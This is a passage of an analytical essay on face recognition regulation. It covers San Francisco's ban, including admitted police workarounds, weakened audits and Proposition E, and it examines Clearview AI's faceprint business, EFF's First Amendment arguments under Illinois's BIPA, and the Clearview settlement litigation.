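San Francisco's count of five searches is lower than Austin's thirteen, but that does not show that its police follow the rules more closely. San Francisco's figure comes from the police department's own summary, while the Post compiled Austin's from public records requests and documents supplied by confidential sources. The same methods might have turned up more searches in San Francisco. The department's count is also unsettled, since Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reported that police had admitted to getting around the ban six times.

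Any count of this kind is a minimum. Investigators rarely mention face recognition in police reports, and prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about it. When one force runs a search for another, the log stays with the force that ran it, so a request made by phone may leave no record in San Francisco.

By contrast, San Francisco police search the license plate reader database themselves, and the system logs their searches. A routine audit in May 2026 found nearly 300 "improper inquiries" over the previous year, according to 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?*. The audit did not measure how often officers seek illegal face recognition searches, but it shows that auditors can find violations when they have a log to examine. It also shows that a handful of confessed searches is weak evidence that few others took place.

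### The Secure Justice lawsuit

Secure Justice, a nonprofit that monitors police surveillance, sued the city in July 2024. Its executive director, Brian Hofer, helped draft the ordinance and says that police ignored every notice he sent asking them to correct violations. Secure Justice alleges in the suit that police outsourced face recognition to Daly City and the fusion center, and that the department failed to submit 42 of the policies that the ordinance requires for surveillance technology already in use.

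The city's records give more support to the claim about missing policies, though the numbers differ. The auditors found that 31 technologies from before the ordinance still lacked an approved policy, and 22 of them belonged to the police. The face recognition claim rests on searches the police have admitted, but the city can argue over whether it has corrected those violations and whether the December 2019 wording covers them.

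The suit's larger claim relied on the 180-day deadline for submitting those policies. Five months after the suit began, an ordinance in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2024), which Peskin sponsored, removed that deadline but left the ban unchanged. In mid-2026 Hofer told 48 Hills that Secure Justice was still litigating. Until a court rules, the suit's claims remain allegations, though the police have conceded some of them elsewhere.

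### Proposition E

In March 2024 San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, a police measure that Breed put forward and the technology billionaire Chris Larsen helped pay for. EFF campaigned against it and flew a plane over the city to urge people to vote no. It passed with 60 percent of the vote, according to Wired's *5 Years After San Francisco Banned Face Recognition, Voters Ask for More* (2024).

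The measure's text, in the San Francisco Department of Elections' *Proposition E* (2024), does not mention face recognition or amend the ban. It mainly weakens the rule requiring approval for new surveillance technology. Police may now use a new technology for a year before they submit a policy, and may continue afterward unless the supervisors reject it. This trial period does not legalize face recognition, because the ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of Chapter 19B of the city code.

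It is less clear whether the ban still covers drones and public safety cameras. Proposition E exempts both from Chapter 19B, which contains the ban. In a ballot summary that Mission Local quoted, the City Attorney's Office concluded that police could therefore use drones and cameras "including those with facial recognition technology". EFF's lawyers disagreed. Matthew Guariglia, an EFF policy analyst, told Mission Local that the ban was "pretty clear" and that the measure did not change it.

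The text supports the city's position on drones. Under it, police use of drones "shall not be subject to the requirements of Chapter 19B", and the new drone chapter overrides any conflicting ordinance. EFF has a better case on cameras, because the camera rules contain no such override. It could also argue that software on an office computer is not a drone, so an officer who later ran drone footage through it would still break the ban. The 2025 auditors agreed with the city on drones and wrote that police pursuit drones "may use facial recognition technology". This is their interpretation of the law, not evidence that police have flown such a drone.

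The supervisors could remove the doubt by stating that the ban covers drones and cameras. This requires eight of their 11 votes through the end of 2026 and a simple majority after that.

### Less oversight

Because police can break the ban in secret, enforcing it depends on people assigned to check for violations. The 2025 auditors found that no city body was responsible for monitoring compliance with important parts of the ordinance. Departments report complaints against themselves, and if they leave one out, the Board of Supervisors and the public have no way to learn of it. The Committee on Information Technology, which administers the ordinance, had assigned one full-time employee to it, while San Jose's privacy and AI team had four full-time employees and one part-time employee.

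The auditors also thought the ordinance wasted effort. A device that anonymously counts people entering a park goes through the same approval process as a drone, while the district attorney and the sheriff can avoid the process for much riskier tools. The auditors recommended matching the scrutiny to the risk, as San Jose does. The supervisors rejected this, replying that the committee already took a risk-based approach in practice.

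The audit is the fullest official account of the ordinance, but it did not test the ban itself. The auditors checked whether departments had followed the steps for acquiring technology and filed their reports, looking at one technology from each department in their samples. These checks would not have caught a detective who emailed a photo to a friend in another force to run a face recognition search.

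Even so, the city has reduced this limited oversight. The December 2024 ordinance required surveillance reports every two years instead of every year. It no longer required departments to describe what data they had shared with outside bodies, though it did require them to summarize complaints about receiving face recognition results. In July 2026 the supervisors voted 7 to 4 for a 362-page ordinance that, among many other changes, cut the Controller's compliance audits from yearly to every five years (Mission Local, 2026). The City Attorney's Office had worked with a Stanford lab that used AI to find redundancies in the city's code. Supervisor Jackie Fielder objected that frequent audits were "crucial to honoring civil liberties".

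Audits were already slow. The one published in October 2025 examined departments' reports from 2022 and 2023. A five-year interval makes it much more likely that audits will find problems too late for anyone to act on them. Lee Hepner, who helped write the ordinance as an aide to Peskin, told the San Francisco Public Press that by then the city could have erased the surveillance data and the time limit for a lawsuit could have passed.

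Private lawsuits would matter more with fewer audits, but Supervisor Matt Dorsey wants to discourage those lawsuits as well. In September 2025 he introduced a bill to end attorney fee awards in these cases. He argued that the fees were "incentivizing baseless but costly lawsuits" and had wasted hundreds of thousands of dollars. He also called the ordinance an "onerous mess". EFF replied that residents usually cannot enforce a law without a lawyer, and that fee awards are routine in civil rights, labor and environmental law.

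EFF has the stronger argument. The ordinance awards fees only to plaintiffs who win, and only after the city has had 30 days to fix the problem, so a lawyer who brings a baseless suit collects no fees. Dorsey can fairly point out that the city pays its own lawyers even when it wins, but ending fee awards would not refund that money. EFF weakened its reply by citing the roughly $70 million the city paid to settle police misconduct suits between 2010 and 2023. 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* pointed out that nearly all of that money settled suits over matters such as deaths, violence and wrongful arrests, not surveillance. Dorsey's bill was still pending in July 2026.

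### Bans elsewhere

Other cities have had similar trouble. The Markup (2021) reviewed 17 bans and reported that police saw ways to keep using face recognition despite them. When Pittsburgh passed its ban in 2020, councilman Ricky Burgess called it "window dressing" because the city's police could still get face recognition through the state of Pennsylvania, which the council couldn't control.

New Orleans went further than San Francisco and loosened its ban in 2022. The Washington Post (2025) revealed that the city's police also received live face recognition alerts from a private camera network, the kind of scanning that EFF most fears.

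EFF still counts New Orleans among its 17 communities with bans, so its list is better read as a record of laws passed than of bans in force. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, had counted 21 cities or counties in 11 states, plus the state of Vermont, by May 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. That is the best available tally, but it is also a count of laws passed, and the number of places where police may not use face recognition at all is probably smaller.

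## Clearview AI and the limits of consent

Clearview AI is an American company that collects photos from public web pages, makes faceprints from them, and sells searches of those faceprints to police and other government agencies. It does not ask the people in the photos for permission. Both of EFF's rules, the ban for governments and the consent requirement for companies, apply to Clearview because it makes the faceprints and governments use them.

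### What Clearview sells

A customer uploads a photo of an unknown person, and Clearview returns other photos of that person with links to the pages where it found them. Judge Hamilton of the federal appeals court in Chicago noted in *In re Clearview AI* (2026) that a search can reveal someone's identity, relationships, politics and religion. Unlike a mugshot database, which contains people whom police have arrested, Clearview's can contain anyone whose picture is online, even if somebody else posted it.

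Few people had heard of Clearview before January 2020, when Kashmir Hill wrote about it in the New York Times under the headline "The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It". A search for Hill's face returned photos going back a decade, some of which she had never seen.

Fortune reported in 2020 that Clearview had about 3 billion images. Its chief executive told Biometric Update in 2024 that it had reached 50 billion, and Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*, now lists more than 70 billion. These figures come from the company and count images, not people. Mobile Fortify, the immigration agents' app, draws on separate government databases that hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

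Walmart and the NBA were among Clearview's early clients, but it now sells only to government agencies and their contractors. ICE paid it $224,000 in August 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI wins biometrics contract with U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. In September 2025, ICE awarded Clearview another contract without seeking competing bids. The federal spending database, USAspending (2025), lists $3.75 million for the first year and up to $9.225 million in all. The first year ended on September 4, 2026, with an option to continue until September 2027.

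Customs and Border Protection bought 15 one-year Clearview licenses for $225,000 in February 2026. Biometric Update reported that the licenses were for its National Targeting Center and Border Patrol intelligence units, and that the agency had placed orders of $30,000 and $15,000 for two Border Patrol sectors the previous June. The FBI, Army special forces and the Bureau of Indian Affairs also use Clearview. Kimery found in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (2026) that the bureau was running searches months before it announced plans to buy six accounts for missing-person cases.

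### What investigators say they gain

The best argument for Clearview is that it can identify people who aren't in any police database. An abused child in a video has no mugshot or driver's license, and a relative's social media photo may be the only way to identify the child. Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, said the software had helped ICE's investigators rescue children from sexual abuse. The federal judge who approved a settlement with Clearview in 2025 noted that its database had helped solve crimes and clear wrongly accused people. Austin police also appear to have used it to identify an assault suspect.

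These accounts are believable, but they come mostly from the company and its customers, and they describe successes. Ton-That also told the BBC that Clearview had handled a million searches, but that figure doesn't show how many found the right person or how many led police to pursue the wrong one.

Police use Clearview for more than the most serious crimes. The official description of ICE's 2025 contract mentions child sexual exploitation and assaults on officers, but contract language quoted by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project covers "a broad range of investigations". In August 2026, Biometric Update reported on court records showing that ICE investigators had used Clearview in surveillance of protests. Police in Dallas have considered using it for trespassing and package theft.

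### One rule for governments, another for companies

EFF does not want to ban all private face recognition. It argues that when governments take a technology away from the public, they often serve the strong against the weak, and it has opposed such efforts before, including over encryption. It also considers some private uses harmless or valuable. People unlock their phones with their faces, and a speaker at a rally might want to demonstrate the technology on a volunteer. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's software to show that it wrongly matched members of Congress with people in arrest photos.

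EFF would therefore require companies to get a person's written consent before collecting or disclosing their faceprint. Companies could never sell faceprints, and would have to store them securely and delete them on time. They also could not charge people more or make them wait longer for refusing consent. People could sue companies that broke these rules.

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) is EFF's model for biometric privacy laws. It requires private companies to get consent before they collect biometrics and lets people sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a BIPA suit over software that suggested whom to tag in photos.

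Fight for the Future wants a wider ban, covering every business open to the public. Portland, Oregon, passed one alongside its ban on government use, but EFF supported only the government part. A written consent requirement would already stop a shop from scanning everyone who walks in, so a ban would matter more where people have little choice about signing, as when an employer or a concert venue asks. EFF's rule against penalizing refusal is meant for such cases, but someone has to prove that the penalty happened. A ban avoids that problem but also forbids the demonstration at the rally.

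### Clearview's free speech defense

The ACLU sued Clearview under BIPA in Illinois state court in 2020. Clearview asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing, among other things, that it had a First Amendment right to use the biometric data it finds, according to Biometric Update. The photos were already public, and Clearview said it was only analyzing them.

This defense was awkward for EFF, which has argued for decades that computer code is speech, and which defends people who film the police. EFF lawyers Schwartz, Crocker and Lynch began their amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case, by conceding that faceprinting gets some First Amendment protection. They reasoned in *Brief of Amicus Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2020) that freedom to publish means little if the government can stop people from gathering information. The Supreme Court once struck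 down a tax on newspapers' ink and paper for a similar reason. Making a faceprint gathers information about a face and creates a new description of it, and Clearview does this to tell its customers something.

The dispute was over how strictly to scrutinize the law. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, the highest level. Intermediate scrutiny requires a substantial public interest and a close fit between that interest and the law, though the law need not be the least restrictive one that would work. EFF gave two reasons for choosing intermediate scrutiny.

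One of EFF's arguments was that Clearview's faceprints do not concern a public matter. EFF compared them to the credit report in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. A company had sent that report to a few paying subscribers who were not allowed to pass it on. Clearview also sells to selected customers who may not redistribute what they get, and it has no reason to think that any particular person in its billions of photos will do anything of public interest. Clearview could reply that catching criminals is a public matter, but EFF argued that this "would prove too much" because any personal data might help solve a crime.

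That answer is only partly convincing. EFF argued that faceprints deserve some protection because of what Clearview later tells the police, but it judged their public importance by the billions of people nobody has searched for. The name of a murder suspect is surely of public interest. The comparison with the credit report is stronger because it concerns how Clearview speaks and to whom.

EFF's other reason was that Clearview's interests are purely economic, which makes its faceprinting commercial speech. But the Supreme Court's definition of commercial speech refers to the economic interests of "the speaker and its audience", and EFF's lawyers did not explain how that covers a detective looking for a suspect, who is not trying to make money. They did show that courts regularly apply the intermediate test to consumer privacy laws, including rules requiring consent before a company sells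 marketing lists based on people's credit histories.

The most useful precedent for a company like Clearview was probably *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, in which the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits on how drug companies' salespeople could use prescription records. EFF argued that the case was different because Vermont had singled out those salespeople to weaken their marketing, while BIPA does not discriminate by speaker or viewpoint.

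The remaining question was whether BIPA fit its purposes. Schwartz and colleagues named three interests Illinois was protecting: privacy, information security, and speech that depends on privacy, such as talking to an investigative reporter without officials finding out. People have lost control of their faceprints, and requiring consent gives it back. Letting people opt out would not, because many will never learn that a company has their faceprint. Clearview objected that BIPA hurt its business. The objection has some force, since nobody can ask the people in billions of photos for permission, so a consent rule is close to a ban for Clearview.

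Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson agreed with EFF on each of these points on August 27, 2021, and let the ACLU's suit go ahead. She had little sympathy for Clearview's business model because, in words that EFF quoted, the company had "forged ahead and blindly created billions of faceprints". The parties settled before a trial could decide whether Clearview had broken BIPA. EFF filed a similar brief in 2021 in federal suits against Clearview that EFF said courts had consolidated in Chicago. Those plaintiffs settled too, so the First Amendment argument has mostly gone untested on appeal in Illinois. Biometric Update reported in May 2025 that an appeals court in California had held that Clearview's data harvesting was not protected speech.

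### Copying a page and measuring a face

EFF has defended companies that copy public web pages in bulk, which is how Clearview gets its photos. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which workers might leave. LinkedIn told hiQ to stop, citing the federal law against computer hacking. EFF supported hiQ in the appeals court, arguing that visiting a page open to everyone is not hacking, even when a program does it. Journalists, researchers and search engines also copy pages this way. The court sided with hiQ in 2019 and 2022, both times at a preliminary stage of the case.

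EFF's two positions are compatible. LinkedIn's argument would have let a website decide who may read its public pages and exposed anyone who ignored that decision to a hacking charge. BIPA requires consent from the person in the photo rather than the website, and only when someone measures the face. Copied photos are also much less dangerous before anyone makes faceprints from them, because nobody can search them for a stranger.

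The line between copying and measuring is less clear in EFF's wider program, though. EFF wants a federal law requiring companies to get consent before they collect or use information about people, not just faceprints. Read literally, that requirement would cover the profiles hiQ copied. EFF can still say hiQ should not face a hacking claim, but it would have to explain why hiQ didn't need the workers' consent.

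EFF's brief includes a harder case, in which a journalist uses faceprints to identify a police officer filmed beating a protester. She needs faceprints of everyone he might be, and BIPA has no general exemption for journalism. Under EFF's argument, the First Amendment would protect her because she is reporting on a public matter, not merely selling a search. But most people in her database will have done nothing newsworthy, and EFF raised that same objection against Clearview. The objection is weak if she uses photos of the city's police officers, but if she copies every face on Facebook, she has built much the same thing as Clearview, even though her motive is better.

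Researchers have a similar problem. EFF praises the ACLU's test of Amazon's software, but the ACLU presumably ran it without written consent from the people in the arrest photos. EFF wants consent laws to exempt "newsworthy information", which could protect both the test and the journalist. The exemption would need careful wording to prevent a company from claiming it by starting a crime news site.

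### What the lawsuits achieved

The ACLU's May 2022 settlement with Clearview permanently bars the company from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with BIPA, and requires it to let Illinois residents opt out. It also banned Clearview from doing business in Illinois for five years, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Clearview AI Gets Settlement Approved in Face-Scan Privacy Case*. Fortune (2024) reported that Clearview could still sell to federal agencies and to police outside Illinois.

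The ACLU lawyer Nathan Wessler said the settlement was the strongest deal available given the limits of Illinois law, according to Axios' *Face recognition settlement highlights lack of federal law* (2022). He may well be right, but Illinois residents got the opt-out that EFF had called ineffective, and Clearview kept the customers that worry EFF most.

The federal suits sought money for people across the country, but Clearview had little. In April 2026 the appeals court in Chicago applied a 2024 amendment to pending BIPA cases. Under the amendment, repeated collection of one person's biometrics by the same method counts as a single violation (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026). Even so, $1,000 for each of a million Illinois residents would come to $1 billion, and the plaintiffs' lawyers valued Clearview at about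 $225 million in January 2024. Private suits are a serious threat to Facebook, but a start-up that cannot pay may go bankrupt.

The lawyers therefore negotiated a payment equivalent to a 23 percent stake in Clearview, worth about $52 million at that valuation. The people in its database would get money if Clearview went public or somebody bought it. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or demand 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of the fund, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. None of the eight original class representatives would agree to the deal, so the lead lawyers found four new ones.

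In the settlement, Clearview accepted no new limits on its business. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia opposed the deal in the trial court, according to Bloomberg Law's *States Granted Leave to Oppose Clearview AI Privacy Settlement* (2024). On appeal, a coalition of states said the settlement should at least let everyone in the country opt out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025). Two class members, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, objected that the settlement tied people's compensation to the growth of the business they were suing, which sells searches of their faces.

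The trial judge approved the settlement in March 2025, but the appeals court threw out that approval on July 13, 2026, on the narrow ground that nobody had negotiated for the people who would get only one share. Hamilton wrote that a fair settlement could give people a stake in Clearview as payment without restricting its business, and he called the claim of people outside the four favored states "speculative". The case is back in the trial court, where the parties can negotiate a new deal, which could look much like the old one.

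### When the customer is a police force

BIPA governs private companies. It does not apply to state and local government agencies, and section 25 also exempts contractors while they are working for those agencies. The exemption does not mention federal agencies, so it would help Clearview less in defending its work for ICE.

The question will become practical for Illinois police around May 2027, when the five-year ban in the ACLU settlement ends. Clearview could then sell searches to an Illinois police department and claim the exemption for government contractors. Its opponents could reply that it made most of its faceprints before any Illinois department hired it, and for customers everywhere. The exemption is also slightly awkward for EFF's brief, because a law that frees government contractors from the consent rule treats some speakers better than others.

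A consent law would not determine how police may search faceprints, even without such an exemption. If a social network got valid consent from its users to make faceprints and let police search them, BIPA would not require a warrant, limit the searches to serious crimes, or stop an officer from arresting the top match without checking it. It also would not cover the mugshots and license photos that governments already hold. Consent is also poorly suited to criminal investigations, because people who expect the police to look for them are unlikely to give it.

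EFF's proposed ban on government use, which also covers searches bought from a company, is meant to fill this gap. But if only one city passed it, Clearview would still have the faceprints and could sell searches to another city. Axios reported that EFF wants a federal ban covering private contractors such as Clearview. Clearview now sells only to governments and their contractors, so a ban at every level of government would make it lose its American customers, and no one would have to settle whether it needed consent.
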